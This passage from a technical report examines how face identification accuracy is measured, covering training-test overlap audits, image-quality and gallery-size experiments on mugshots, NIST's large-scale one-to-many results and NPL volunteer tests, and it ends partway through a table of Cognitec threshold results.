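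Figures from different papers are even harder to compare. Vareto and colleagues also tested an ArcFace model on IJB-C and measured a TPIR of 77.2% at an FPIR of 1%, compared with 95.4% in *IDFace*. They enrolled only one gallery and used their own face detector and different trained weights. An ArcFace result on IJB-C from one study therefore cannot serve as a baseline for another.

### A small network on LFW in July 2026

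In *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, Dumitru and Spînu (2026) tested MobileFaceNet on LFW. MobileFaceNet is a compact network that can run alongside several other detectors on a laptop. They enrolled the 96 people who have at least 15 photos in LFW and used 1,577 other photos of them as mated probes. They used the 4,069 people with a single photo as strangers, whom the paper calls impostors.

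The system identified 97.0% of the mated probes. It never confused one enrolled person with another and accepted no impostor. All of the roughly 47 errors were photos of enrolled people that the system labelled "unknown". These photos came from 23 of the 96 enrolled people, and the system recognised the other 73 in every photo.

The system accepts a match if the distance between the two embeddings is below 1.0, which for vectors of length 1 is the same as a cosine similarity above 0.5. Dumitru and Spînu also tried other limits:

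| Maximum distance | Enrolled people identified | Impostors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (strict) | 83.0% | 0 |
| 1.0 (used in the system) | 97.0% | 0 |
| 1.2 (loose) | 98.8% | 0 |

An overly strict threshold lowered TPIR by 14 percentage points with no measurable benefit, because even the loosest setting let no impostors through. The test was therefore too easy to show the point at which raising TPIR further would also increase false positives.

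With no false positives in 4,069 searches, the upper 95% confidence limit on FPIR is 0.07%. That is a good result for 96 enrolled people, but it is also consistent with an FMR of nearly 8 in a million. At that rate, about 7% of strangers searched against a gallery of 10,000 people would get a false match.

Dumitru and Spînu regard the similar results with 12 enrolled people (97.1%) and with 96 as a sign of good scalability. But both tests used the same threshold, so the larger gallery would mainly raise the false-positive identification rate (FPIR), and 96 people are too few to show by how much.

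The accuracy figures also leave out every image in which the detector did not find exactly one face, so they measure the recogniser rather than the whole system. The smaller test had 120 mated probes and three errors, but three errors give the reported 97.1% only if about 103 images were counted. The other 17 or so were apparently excluded. If those count as misses, as in NIST's method, TPIR falls to about 83%. A similar share of exclusions in the larger test would lower its 97.0% by about as much. The excluded images are not necessarily difficult, since LFW photos often show bystanders and a second face is enough to exclude an image.

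### Finding test people in the training data

These tests are meant to show how a model handles people it has never seen. But the same people can easily appear in the training and test sets, because both consist largely of celebrity photos from the web. Wu and colleagues (2024), whose study Dai and colleagues cite, found that 46.93% of LFW identities are in MS1MV2, a popular training set.

In November 2026, Dai and colleagues published an audit of WebFace42M, a training set with 42 million images of about two million people. Its developers had said they removed anyone who also appears in IJB-C. They compared embeddings and deleted matches with a similarity above 0.7, a threshold they had chosen by hand.

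A fixed similarity threshold is hard to justify, because a search through two million faces will find a close lookalike for almost anyone. Dai and colleagues therefore measured how similar the best match is by chance. They picked 4,000 people from WebFace42M, excluded each person's own entry and searched for the most similar face among the rest. Only 0.1% of these searches returned a similarity above 0.52, so they set the threshold there. Then they searched for the people in IJB-C, using up to eight photos of each, and flagged everyone whose best match exceeded the threshold. They computed all embeddings with a model trained on a different dataset, because a model trained on WebFace42M would have embedded its training faces differently from new ones.

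The audit flagged 510 of 3,567 IJB-C subjects (14.3%), of whom 148 were above even the developers' limit of 0.7. One person then checked 100 of the flagged cases by eye and could not judge 42 of them, usually because the matching training image was blank or too blurred. Of the other 58, 40 were real matches. Weighting for how the sample was drawn gives a confirmation rate of 69.2%, so about 9.9% of IJB-C subjects are probably in the training set. The estimate would be about 7% if all the unclear cases were false matches and 11% if all were real.

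The check also shows that the calibration underestimated the false-positive rate. A rate of 0.1% would mean about four wrong flags among 3,567 people, but a confirmation rate of 69.2% implies more than 150 wrong flags. One likely reason is that each IJB-C subject had up to eight photos, and so up to eight chances of a high score, while the calibration searches used one. Damaged training images probably also contributed. 30 entries in WebFace42M account for 184 of the 510 flags, and many of the weakest flags are matches to images without a recognisable face.

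The overlap between training and test sets varies by pair. The audit found hardly any LFW people in WebFace42M, which suggests that the developers did remove them, but it flagged 88.6% of the people in MS1MV3, another training set, as also appearing in WebFace42M.

### How overlap changes the error rates

Dai and colleagues measured how that large overlap affected accuracy. They used a single vision transformer, trained on WebFace42M, to compare photos from MS1MV3, first with everyone included and then without the people they had flagged. They also merged duplicate identities in the second set.

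| FMR | FNMR with everyone included | FNMR without flagged people | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.46% | 1.65% | 3.6-fold |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.71% | 4.49% | 6.3-fold |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.38% | 19.14% | 13.9-fold |

The misses increase partly because the model's embeddings of an unfamiliar person's photos are less similar to each other. Even at the old threshold for an FMR of 10⁻⁶, the model missed 4.72% of same-person pairs among the remaining people, 3.4 times the previous rate.

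The rest of the increase comes from a change in the threshold. Training pushes the people in the training set apart, including those who look alike. Most pairs of different people score about equally low whether or not the model has seen them before. At the 99.9th percentile, the similarity was 0.149 for familiar people and 0.150 for unfamiliar ones. But the threshold at an FMR of 10⁻⁶ depends only on the highest-scoring one in a million pairs, where the similarity was 0.31 for familiar people and 0.53 for unfamiliar ones. Removing the flagged people therefore raised the threshold from 0.34 to 0.53, which multiplied the misses by another factor of 4.1. At an FMR of 10⁻⁴ the threshold hardly moved, which explains the smaller increase there.

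To check whether the smaller number of people was responsible, the team drew 20 random subsets of the same size from the full set. The subsets had FNMRs between 1.24% and 1.87% at an FMR of 10⁻⁶. This rules out size as the cause, but the remaining people could still be harder to recognise for other reasons. Someone who appears in one celebrity dataset but not in a much larger one may be more obscure and have worse or wrongly labelled photos.

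Duplicates may have made the 13.9-fold figure too high. Merging them removed 5% of the remaining identities, compared with 2% of the full set, but it caught only duplicates with a similarity above 0.70. Any that scored between 0.53 and 0.70 would have stayed in the test as apparent false matches and raised the threshold. It is more certain that overlap makes a model look better, since Wu and colleagues found the same when they retrained models with and without the overlapping people. They measured a bias of at most about one percentage point, but in overall verification accuracy rather than at strict thresholds.

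The choice of photos can matter even more than overlap. Dai and colleagues also tested a model trained on MS1MV3 on 150,000 people from WebFace42M who, according to their audit, are not in MS1MV3. With four random photos per person, the model missed 18.5% of same-person pairs at an FMR of 10⁻⁶. With the first four photos in each person's folder, it missed 0.85%, because those photos resemble each other more.

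IJB-C is too small to measure performance reliably at an FMR of 10⁻⁶. Its different-person comparisons are equivalent to only an estimated 2.7 million independent ones, based on how much the FMR varied between repeated random samples of its subjects. At an FMR of 10⁻⁶, these would produce an average of 2.7 false matches, far fewer than the 30 that the rule of 30 requires. IJB-C satisfies that rule at an FMR of 10⁻⁴, and the looser rule of ten at 10⁻⁵.

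### What the audit implies for identification

All the error rates in the audit come from verification, without any gallery searches. But the conversion used to predict TPIR for unflagged people at an FPIR of 1% also works for the full set, and the middle column shows those results.

| People enrolled | Predicted TPIR with everyone included | Predicted TPIR without flagged people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 98.4% |
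| 1,000 | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| 10,000 | 98.6% | 80.9% |

When the test subjects also appear in the training data, the model seems to lose almost no accuracy with a gallery a hundred times larger. Testing on these subjects can therefore hide much of the effect of gallery size.

The increases in misses do not apply to the IJB-C results of models such as AdaFace. Nearly nine in ten people in the MS1MV3 test were familiar to the model, compared with probably about one in ten in IJB-C for a model trained on all of WebFace42M. Most pairs of different people in IJB-C are therefore already unfamiliar to the model, so removing the people who also appear in the training data should move the threshold only slightly. There is little direct evidence from identification tests. Dai and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Dulhanty and Wong that found closed-set rank-1 accuracy of 79.7% for people on the training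 list and 75.7% for others.

Overlap may be a bigger problem for the July 2026 test on LFW. Dumitru and Spînu say that their network was trained on Glint360K. Dai and colleagues describe Glint360K as an extension of MS1MV2, which contains almost half of LFW's identities. The 96 enrolled people are the most photographed in LFW, so the share of them in the training data is probably higher. If so, the network had already been trained on many of the people it had to identify. It would not have had that advantage with the employees of a company that installed the system.

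## Experiments that vary image quality and gallery make-up

A blurred frame in a public dataset such as IJB-C may also be small, dark and taken from the side, so researchers cannot tell from a missed match which of these problems caused it. In controlled experiments, they run repeated searches with photos of the same people, changing one condition each time.

### Nine galleries and four levels of image quality

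In July 2026, Pangelinan and colleagues published a large experiment using MORPH mugshots of 12,926 Black men, all facing the camera in even light. They used the latest photo of each of 2,123 men as a probe. They searched for each man both with and without his older photos in the gallery, so every probe was mated in one search and non-mated in the other.

Four of the galleries contained all 12,926 men, with one, two, three or four photos each. The other five contained between 2,500 and 12,500 men, with two photos each. The gallery photos stayed sharp, but the probes came in four versions:

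- the original mugshot;
- a moderately blurred copy;
- a copy shrunk to 18×18 pixels and enlarged again, which leaves about six pixels between the eyes;
- a copy shrunk to 14×14 pixels and enlarged again, which leaves about five.

The team tested 36 combinations of gallery and probe quality, running each with ten AdaFace models that differed only in their random starting weights.

### Three rules for accepting a match

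The study compares three ways of deciding whether the person in a probe is enrolled:

- **Fixed threshold.** The team set the threshold once, at a similarity of 0.495, using original-quality probes and the gallery with two photos of each of the 12,926 men. They then used it everywhere.
- **Re-tuned threshold.** They set a new threshold for each of the 36 combinations, at the point where the system wrongly rejects enrolled people as often as it wrongly accepts strangers.
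- **Agreement.** All ten models search the gallery. The system accepts the match only if they all rank the same person first, whatever the scores.

The fixed threshold is more realistic than the re-tuned one. According to NIST, a system uses one threshold for every search because it usually cannot be reconfigured according to who is in the photo. Re-tuning requires knowing which probes show enrolled people, which is what the search is meant to determine. Results with the re-tuned threshold estimate what an ideally placed threshold could achieve.

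The results for the gallery with two photos of each of the 12,926 men were as follows.

| Probe quality | Fixed: enrolled accepted | Fixed: strangers rejected | Re-tuned: enrolled accepted | Re-tuned: strangers rejected | Agreement: enrolled accepted | Agreement: strangers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 100% | 93.9% |
| Blurred | 33.0% | 100% | 91.1% | 91.0% | 86.3% | 97.3% |
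| 18×18 pixels | 33.0% | 100% | 89.5% | 89.2% | 84.2% | 96.7% |
| 14×14 pixels | 0.9% | 100% | 64.4% | 65.1% | 33.0% | 98.4% |

With the fixed threshold, the system went from accepting nearly every enrolled person to accepting almost none. At 14×14 pixels, it accepted 0.6% to 1.7% of them, depending on the gallery, and still rejected the strangers. The study defines accuracy as the average of the acceptance rate for enrolled people and the rejection rate for strangers, so accuracy was about 50%, the same as for a system that rejects everybody.

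These degraded probes still count as clean because they were not attacked. With the same people, gallery and threshold, clean accuracy was 99.8% on the original probes and 0.9% on the smallest ones. A clean accuracy figure therefore applies only to the image quality at which it was measured, and a TPIR measured on mugshots is little guide to performance on security-camera stills.

### How good the agreement rule is

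The agreement rule was 96–97% accurate on original probes and 63–72% accurate at 14×14 pixels. It works because nearly every model gives the same name for a sharp photo of an enrolled person, while different models match a stranger to different people. With original probes, the ten models named an average of about four different people for each stranger. Most of the rule's errors on good photos came from strangers for whom all ten models picked the same lookalike. These errors gave the rule an FPIR of 6–8%, compared with at most 0.5% for the re-tuned threshold.

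On degraded probes, agreement and the re-tuned threshold were about equally accurate but made different errors. Agreement missed more enrolled people but accepted fewer strangers. The threshold also accepted many enrolled people under the wrong name. When an enrolled person was accepted at 14×14 pixels, the match was correct 97–99% of the time with agreement and 66–84% with the re-tuned threshold. TPIR counts only correct matches, so it was lower than the acceptance rates in the table. Multiplying those rates by the share of correct matches gives a TPIR of roughly 27–46% for agreement and 42–60% for the re-tuned threshold.

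Pangelinan and colleagues conclude that agreement is more reliable about identity than even an ideal threshold, but the two rules were not equally strict. At 14×14 pixels, the re-tuned threshold had an FPIR of 28–38%, compared with 2–3% for agreement. A stricter threshold would also have returned fewer wrong names, since the fixed threshold correctly identified all of the few enrolled people it accepted. Agreement also used ten models, while each threshold used only one. A threshold on the average score of all ten might have done better.

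The rule still needs tuning, because the number of models works much like a threshold. With original-quality probes, two models agreed on a name for 35–40% of strangers, while ten did so for 6–8%. With the lowest-quality probes, accuracy was highest with three or four models, because each additional model is another chance to miss an enrolled person.

### Why image quality mattered more than the gallery

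In *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023) blurred and shrank MORPH probes step by step and searched them with ArcFace, AdaFace and MagFace. With all three models, the right person's score fell steadily, but the highest score of anyone else in the gallery hardly changed. This is probably because blur removes the details that identify a person, while a large gallery always contains someone who is moderately similar.

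A larger gallery raises the best stranger's score, but only slowly. In the July 2026 experiment, enrolling 12,500 men instead of 2,500 raised the re-tuned threshold from 0.472 to 0.495 on original probes. Switching from original to 14×14 probes had a larger effect, lowering the threshold from 0.495 to 0.322 with 12,500 men enrolled.

However, the comparison depends on the ranges tested. Image quality went from nearly perfect to nearly useless, while the number of people grew only fivefold. NIST's gallery of 12 million people is almost a thousand times larger than the largest one in the experiment, and the formula for gallery size implies a much stricter threshold there. Larger galleries might also undermine the agreement rule, since they are more likely to contain a lookalike whom all ten models pick. Within the tested range, though, FPIR under agreement was slightly higher with 2,500 men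 than with 12,500, perhaps because the models were less likely to pick different people when they had fewer to choose from.

The number of photos per person affected the acceptance rate more than the number of people in the gallery. With the fixed threshold and 18×18 probes, the system accepted 22.8% of enrolled people when each had one gallery photo, 33.0% with two, 39.8% with three and 43.7% with four. Each extra photo helped less than the one before. With two photos each, the rate stayed at 33.0% in every gallery from 2,500 to 12,500 men, as expected if adding other people does not change the correct match's score.

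Gallery size also affects how convincing a false match looks to people. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* tested police-style lineups that included the top-ranked stranger from a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 mugshots, with the other five photos kept the same. Participants were more likely to pick the innocent person, and more confident when they did, if the photo came from a larger gallery. The experiment used only eight suspects, all Black men.

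### Demographic make-up

False matches are more common within a demographic group, so the number of enrolled people from the probe's own group matters most. The same lineup study notes that doubling the number of men makes men harder to identify but has no noticeable effect on women. In *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (2021), one group made up 75% or 90% of some galleries, and the risk of a false match grew for the majority group.

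Unequal group sizes can look like a difference in how well a model recognises each group. Bhatta and colleagues measured the distance, in standard deviations, between the right person's scores and the best stranger's scores. In the full dataset, which has about twice as many Black women as white women, the distance with ArcFace was 6.93 for Black women and 7.28 for white women. When the team enrolled 2,797 people from each group, with one photo each, the figures were 6.82 and 6.84. The gap between Black and white women also disappeared with AdaFace, but not with MagFace. The gap between men and women remained with all three models. In the balanced test, ArcFace reached 8.43 for white men and 9.55 for Black men.

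Women also fared worse on degraded probes. When probes were shrunk to 28×28 pixels, ArcFace ranked the wrong person first in more than 10% of searches for women. The study calls these errors false positives, but every probe had a mate in the gallery, so they are rank-1 misses. Pangelinan and colleagues cite this study and two later ones by their group, including *When Probe and Gallery are Low Quality* (2026), as reporting error rates above 20% and large demographic differences when the probe image, the gallery image or both are of poor quality.

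### When several problems occur together

Changing one condition at a time can make a model look safer than it is. In *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) used an app to add dark sunglasses to 15,088 good photos. They chose a level of blur and a reduced resolution that each lowered scores about as much as the sunglasses did, then combined each with the sunglasses. The table shows how many of 575 white women and 575 white men AdaFace ranked below a stranger.

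| Change to the probe | Women misidentified | Men misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Sunglasses | 3 | 0 |
| Blur | 1 | 0 |
| Low resolution | 0 | 0 |
| Sunglasses and blur | 26 | 9 |
| Sunglasses and low resolution | 19 | 5 |

The effects on the scores were roughly additive. For women, sunglasses and blur each cut the right person's lead over the highest-scoring stranger by about 0.19, and together they cut it by 0.37. Errors increased much faster than the lead shrank, because a smaller lead causes no error until it reaches zero. A model can therefore pass every single-condition test and still fail on blurred footage of someone in sunglasses.

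Tian and colleagues recovered 28–38% of the lost lead without retraining the model by adding sunglasses to all the gallery photos. In a separate test, they replaced 23% of the training photos with photos of the same people in sunglasses, which reduced errors for women by 43%.

### Using the ranks of a person's other photos

If the top-matching person has several photos in the gallery, the ranks of their other photos can help show whether the probe is of an enrolled person. If the match is correct, all of that person's photos should rank near the top. A stranger may match one photo because of a similar beard or expression, while the matched person's other photos rank far lower. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* tested this idea in August 2025 with four gallery photos per person. A small neural network used the ranks of the top match's other three photos to predict whether the person in the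 probe was enrolled.

With AdaFace, the network was right for 97.7% of good probes of Black men in MORPH, 97.4% of blurred ones and 93.3% of ones shrunk to 28×28 pixels. Simulated air turbulence hardly affected accuracy either. The method depends on a good recognition model, though. With FaceNet, an older model, accuracy on shrunken probes was between 50% and 54%, close to guessing.

The 2025 study reports that an ordinary score threshold was only 71.4% accurate on good probes, but that figure is doubtful. Pangelinan and colleagues also used AdaFace and mugshots of Black men from MORPH, and their threshold was 99.8% accurate. The 2025 study probably set its threshold badly, which would exaggerate the advantage of using ranks. On shrunken probes, fusing the four gallery photos into one representation before scoring was 93.5% accurate, slightly better than using ranks.

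The researchers also trained a separate network for each demographic group and type of degradation. Like the re-tuned threshold, this approach relies on the probe's condition being known in advance. The results do not show how well a single network would handle a mixture of good and bad photos.

### Artificial and real degradation

These experiments change only one thing at a time, so they can show that blur or low resolution by itself causes misses. Their numbers are less certain to apply elsewhere. The July 2026 experiment covers one demographic group and ten near-identical models, so it does not show whether models with different architectures or training photos would agree as often. The fall in the right person's score applies more generally, since it occurred with three differently trained models in the 2023 study.

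In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) generated artificial faces, changed their contrast, brightness, blur, pose or resolution, and searched galleries of 167 faces using ArcFace at a fixed threshold. Misses rose most with blur and low resolution, while false positives were generally most common near the original quality. But low contrast and excessive brightness could also produce many false positives, so a fixed threshold does not protect people outside the gallery from false matches in every kind of poor image. The probes of enrolled people were altered copies of their gallery images, so the test left out the normal differences between two photos of the same person.

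Artificially shrunken photos also lack the sensor noise and compression of real footage, so a model chosen for its accuracy on them may do worse on real low-resolution faces than one trained on sharp photos. *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (Luevano, Öztürk and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of a compact model trained on photos shrunk to different sizes. A version trained on 28×28 photos did best on artificially shrunken test images, with 80.7% verification accuracy compared with 78.9% for the model trained on sharp photos. On TinyFace, a collection of faces that were small when the camera captured them, the same version scored 49.3 on a 100-point measure of how highly the right person's images rank, compared with 52.6 for the model trained on sharp photos. A version trained on 56×56 photos did best there, with 54.7.

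## NIST's large-scale tests on unpublished images

NIST runs face searches on real photos from police custody, visa offices and border crossings, and never releases the photos. Its one-to-many test uses galleries of up to 12 million people. The current series began in February 2018 as part of the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT). According to the programme's web page, *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), NIST has since renamed it the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE).

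### How the test works

According to Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, developers must first show high accuracy in NIST's verification test. They can then enter the one-to-many test for free by sending a compiled library, which NIST can run but whose workings it cannot see. Each developer may submit one algorithm every four months. NIST does not train or adjust the algorithms, because customers rarely do.

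The algorithm builds a gallery from photos that NIST supplies, and NIST then runs the mated and non-mated searches separately. In the 2021 edition, NIST kept 331,201 people out of the gallery for the non-mated searches. Searching for each of them among 12 million gallery photos takes almost four trillion comparisons. At an FPIR of 0.25%, about 828 of these searches return a false match, which corresponds to an FMR of roughly one in five billion. IJB-C is far too small to measure a rate this low.

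Developers cannot train on NIST's test images because NIST does not publish them, which removes one of the main doubts about scores on LFW and IJB-C. They may still have trained on other photos of the same people, and outsiders cannot rule this out because developers do not disclose their training data. A developer can also submit several versions over the years and advertise the one that scores best.

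Most of the algorithms NIST tests are prototypes from companies' research laboratories, and a few come from universities. The developers keep the architectures secret, so NIST knows little about them, and an attack study that uses ArcFace or AdaFace cannot take its clean accuracy from NIST's results. The test does show how accurate commercial face search is with millions of people enrolled, which experiments with a few thousand people cannot show.

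### The photos

Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a developer's summary of its NIST results, lists these searches:

| Probe | Gallery photos | People enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Mugshot | Mugshots | 1.6 million or 12 million |
| Webcam photo | Mugshots | 1.6 million |
| Profile (side view) | Mugshots | 1.6 million |
| Border photo | Visa photos | 1.6 million |
| Kiosk photo | Visa photos | 1.6 million |
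| Border photo, at least 10 years newer | Border photos | 1.6 million |
| Mugshot, at least 12 years newer | Mugshots | 3 million |

Mugshots are mostly excellent because an attendant is present when they are taken. The webcam photos come from similar detention settings but are lower quality. Visa photos, taken in immigration offices, are good. Border photos, taken in airport immigration lanes, are medium quality.

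Algorithms did worst on kiosk photos, which come from ATM-like machines used by registered travellers and were not originally intended for automated recognition. Part of the face may be cut off, or the person may be looking down. In 2021, even the more accurate algorithms often missed over 20% of enrolled people in these photos. Grother and colleagues give this summary figure without a gallery size or FPIR. Side views were also hard, but a few algorithms matched them to frontal mugshots almost as well as the best algorithms of about 2010 had matched two frontal photos.

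### Investigation and identification

NIST reports results in two modes. In investigation mode, there is no threshold, and a person reviews a ranked list of candidates. NIST may count only the first candidate or as many as 50. Every search returns candidates, so only the reviewer can prevent a false identification. In *Face Recognition*, slides for a working group of the International Federation for Information Processing, Grother (2026) therefore treats the false alarm rate of a police search as a joint result of the algorithm and the human.

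In identification mode, which Grother also calls "lights out", NIST sets a threshold to meet a target FPIR. Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N* gives the target for the main comparison as 0.3%. People seldom check the results of systems that run in this mode. NIST recommends the thresholded results to users such as airlines that board passengers by face, and the ranked results to police investigating a past crime.

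Miss rates can be much higher with a score threshold than without one. In the 2021 edition, with 12 million mugshots enrolled and an FPIR of 0.1%, NEC-3, from the Japanese company NEC, and one other algorithm missed 3% to 5% of enrolled people. The other twelve leading algorithms each missed more than 8%. Without a threshold, the leading algorithms missed far fewer, so in most of its failed searches NEC-3 had probably ranked the right person first, but with a score below the threshold.

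In a 2026 example from Grother, the gallery held one 2004 portrait of Grother among 12 million other people, and ten algorithms searched it with other photos of Grother. Some very difficult photos, including a side view from 2014, returned the portrait at rank 1 with a high score. One photo returned it at rank 1 with a weak score, which is a hit in investigation mode but could easily be a miss in identification mode. With another, only one algorithm found the portrait, at rank 15, and a further photo did not return it in the top 50.

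### Results from 2018 to 2026

The 2018 edition already used 26.6 million photos of 12.3 million people, according to NIST. By then, at least 30 developers had overtaken the best algorithm of late 2013, mainly by switching to deep neural networks. Grother illustrates the longer trend with two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2014 algorithm from Cogent scored the pair so low that 48% of different-person pairs would score at least as high. With a 2025 algorithm from Paravision, fewer than one different-person pair in two million would score as high as the Lennon pair.

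NEC's *NIST Validation* and Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* quote mugshot-search results from NIST's tables for 2022 and 2023. The table lists these results beside older figures that are no longer current.

| Edition | Algorithm | People enrolled | FPIR | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (history) | Most accurate | 12 million | 100% (no threshold) | 0.31% |
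| 2021 (history) | Most accurate | 12 million | 100% (no threshold) | about 0.1% |
| 2021 (history) | SenseTime-004 and NEC-3 | 12 million | 0.1% | 3–5% |
| 2022 | NEC-005 | not stated | 0.1% | 0.17% |
| 2023 | IDEMIA | 12 million | not stated | 0.12% |

With no threshold applied, the best algorithm of 2021 missed about a third as many people as the best of 2019. The drop came partly from better software and partly from a change to the test images. In March 2020, NIST removed images that should never have been in the test, such as side views, tattoos of faces and photographs hanging on the wall behind the person. This lowered the miss rate of every algorithm.

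The drop at an FPIR of 0.1% is much larger, from at least 3% in 2021 to 0.17% in 2022. An improvement of that size in about a year is possible, but the two figures may not be comparable. NEC does not say whether the gallery held 1.6 million or 12 million people, and a smaller gallery allows a lower threshold. Corrections to NIST's identity labels could also have had a large effect at such a low FPIR.

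For 2023, Biometric Update writes that IDEMIA, a French company, correctly matched 99.88% of 12 million faces, but 12 million is the size of the gallery, not the number of searches. Other companies' algorithms were less accurate. Neurotechnology reports that its algorithm had a miss rate of 0.65% in identification mode with the same gallery size, probably at NIST's usual FPIR of 0.3%.

NIST updated the one-to-many results on July 17, 2025, and then paused its face tests for a system upgrade, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*. QazSmartVision led in five categories at that point. The test was running again by August 2026, when IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it ranked first in searches with border photos and in every type of mugshot identification, including the search of 12 million people.

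The announcement contains no miss rates. The company says it made over 40% fewer errors on border photos than with its 2025 entry, but that could mean a fall from 1% to 0.6% or from 0.2% to 0.12%. Companies also choose which ranking to announce. ROC (2025), for example, advertised first place among Western vendors for investigative searches of 1.6 million people. These announcements help identify which algorithms lead NIST's tables, but ranks don't measure clean accuracy.

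According to Grother's June 2026 summary of the technology, a face search will succeed 100% of the time if the user has a recent leading algorithm, the person is enrolled, the enrolled photo is not too old, the image has few quality problems and nobody has manipulated it. The 100% is a rule of thumb rather than a measured rate, and Grother adds caveats about twins, covered faces, attacks and demographics. Because the claim excludes manipulated images, it applies only to clean images, and an algorithm that succeeds under these conditions can still fail against an attacker.

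### Ageing, gallery size and image type

Miss rates generally rise slowly with gallery size, but the age of the enrolled photo matters more. Grother and colleagues enrolled the earliest photo of each of 3.1 million adults and searched with 10.3 million photos taken up to 18 years later. At an FPIR of 1%, every algorithm's miss rate depended considerably more on the time between photos than on gallery size, which ranged up to 12 million people. The better algorithms made fewer errors after 18 years than mid-ranking ones did after four.

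Faces change fastest in the teenage years. Grother's 2026 slides include results for an algorithm that Clearview AI submitted in February 2024. NIST searched border photos against a gallery of 1.6 million people, balanced by sex and age group. Among people enrolled as young teenagers, the algorithm missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males ten years later. Grother gives no FPIR beside these figures. Accuracy was best for people enrolled between the ages of 30 and 60. Ageing affected some other algorithms much less. A TPIR measured on recent photos of adults could therefore be far too high for a passport database that includes children.

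Image type also affects the miss rate when the algorithm and FPIR stay the same. At an FPIR of 0.1%, NEC-005 missed 0.17% of people in mugshots and 1.20% in webcam photos, about seven times as many. The gap between mugshots and border photos is smaller. ID Tech Wire reports that an older IDEMIA algorithm missed 0.16% of people in mugshots and 0.35% in border photos, both with 1.6 million people enrolled and an FPIR of 0.3%.

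These comparisons involve different people as well as different cameras, so they do not isolate the effect of image quality the way the experiments on blurred and shrunken mugshots do. Their advantage is that they use real poor-quality images. Grother says that users should expect face recognition to work only within a "capture envelope", a range of acceptable pose, lighting, sharpness and other conditions. The head may turn or nod by only 5 degrees and tilt by only 8 degrees. Leading algorithms often succeed far outside these limits, as the side view of Grother shows, but less dependably.

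### The remaining errors

Grother lists four things that still cause good verification algorithms to fail in 2026: very poor image quality, long-term ageing, children and injuries. All of them lower the right person's score, and the 2021 edition gave almost the same causes for the remaining rank-1 misses in one-to-many searches.

With a strict threshold, high scores between different people matter equally. In the search of 12 million mugshots, Grother attributes them to twins, siblings and identity-label errors, in which one person appears under two IDs. As in the celebrity photos that Dai and colleagues tested, such label errors raise the threshold and cause extra misses. Some of the 3–5% of misses in 2021 were therefore probably due to NIST's labels, and these label errors would have affected even a perfect algorithm.

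Relabelling cannot remove false positives caused by twins. According to Grother, about 0.7% of people in the United States are identical twins, which would mean about 2,300 of the 331,201 people in the non-mated searches. If one in seven of them had their twin in the gallery, and the algorithm matched them all, they alone would produce an FPIR of about 0.1%. Fraternal twins are more common but look less alike, and algorithms sometimes reject them at strict thresholds.

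Poor images can also cause false positives. Grother shows a 32-by-24-pixel face that gets a high score against a different person, and recommends keeping such images out of the system. In the experiments with shrunken mugshots, a fixed threshold rejected nearly all people who were not enrolled, but those searches used sharp gallery photos and one group of models.

The FPIR at a given threshold also differs greatly between groups of people. Grother gives an example in which the threshold was set for an FPIR of 0.2% (one in 500), but about one in 16 searches for East Asian women returned a false match, compared with about one in 1,300 for Eastern European men.

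NIST's mugshot results also leave out some errors that happen in practice. Real databases contain rotated pictures, unreadable files, photos of several people and photos with no face. Grother and colleagues kept such images to a minimum in the mugshot tests. They advise operators to add the share of unmatchable images in their own database to every miss rate that NIST reports. If 0.5% of a database's images were unmatchable, they would cause several times as many misses as the best algorithms make on NIST's mugshots.

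## Tests with volunteers enrolled in police databases

NIST works with photos that the authorities already hold, so its results depend partly on how accurately those photos are labeled with identities. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, instead uses volunteers and adds their photos to a gallery of police mugshots. It therefore knows who is in every probe and whether that person is enrolled.

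The photos date from July and August 2022. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) first used them to test NEC software for the police in London and South Wales. NPL has since used them to test software from Cognitec, IDEMIA and Corsight.

### 401 volunteers and 180,000 custody photos

The volunteers were 401 people aged 12 to 76. Most came from agencies that supply actors and extras, and the under-18s were police cadets. The dataset contains four kinds of photo:

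- 684 custody-style photos, taken indoors in even light against a plain grey background;
- 1,135 smartphone photos like those an officer might take of someone in the street;
- 1,080 digital camera photos with uncontrolled lighting and backgrounds;
- 1,015 selfies, in which people could pose as they liked.

NPL enrolled one custody-style photo of each volunteer and used the other 3,513 photos as mated probes. London's Metropolitan Police supplied the rest of the gallery, about 180,000 custody photos of roughly 116,000 people. These include about 30,000 photos each of Asian women, Asian men, Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Gallery size in these tests is the number of images, not people.

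For the non-mated searches, NPL used all 3,914 photos and left the volunteer's own enrolled photo out of the gallery. If the software cannot process a probe, NPL counts the search as returning nobody, as NIST does.

The volunteers included one pair of identical twins. No search misidentified one as the other, but their photos scored as high against each other as two photos of the same person normally do. NPL left these comparisons out of the false-positive results. If it had included them, nearly every non-mated search for either twin would probably have returned the other, which would have added about 0.5 percentage points to FPIR at most thresholds.

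### The Cognitec algorithm at different thresholds

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (October 2025) covers Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5, which British police use to search the Police National Database of custody photos from across the country. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 mated searches. In two of the other three, it ranked the right person second, and in the last it could not process the selfie.

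| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.91% | 100% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
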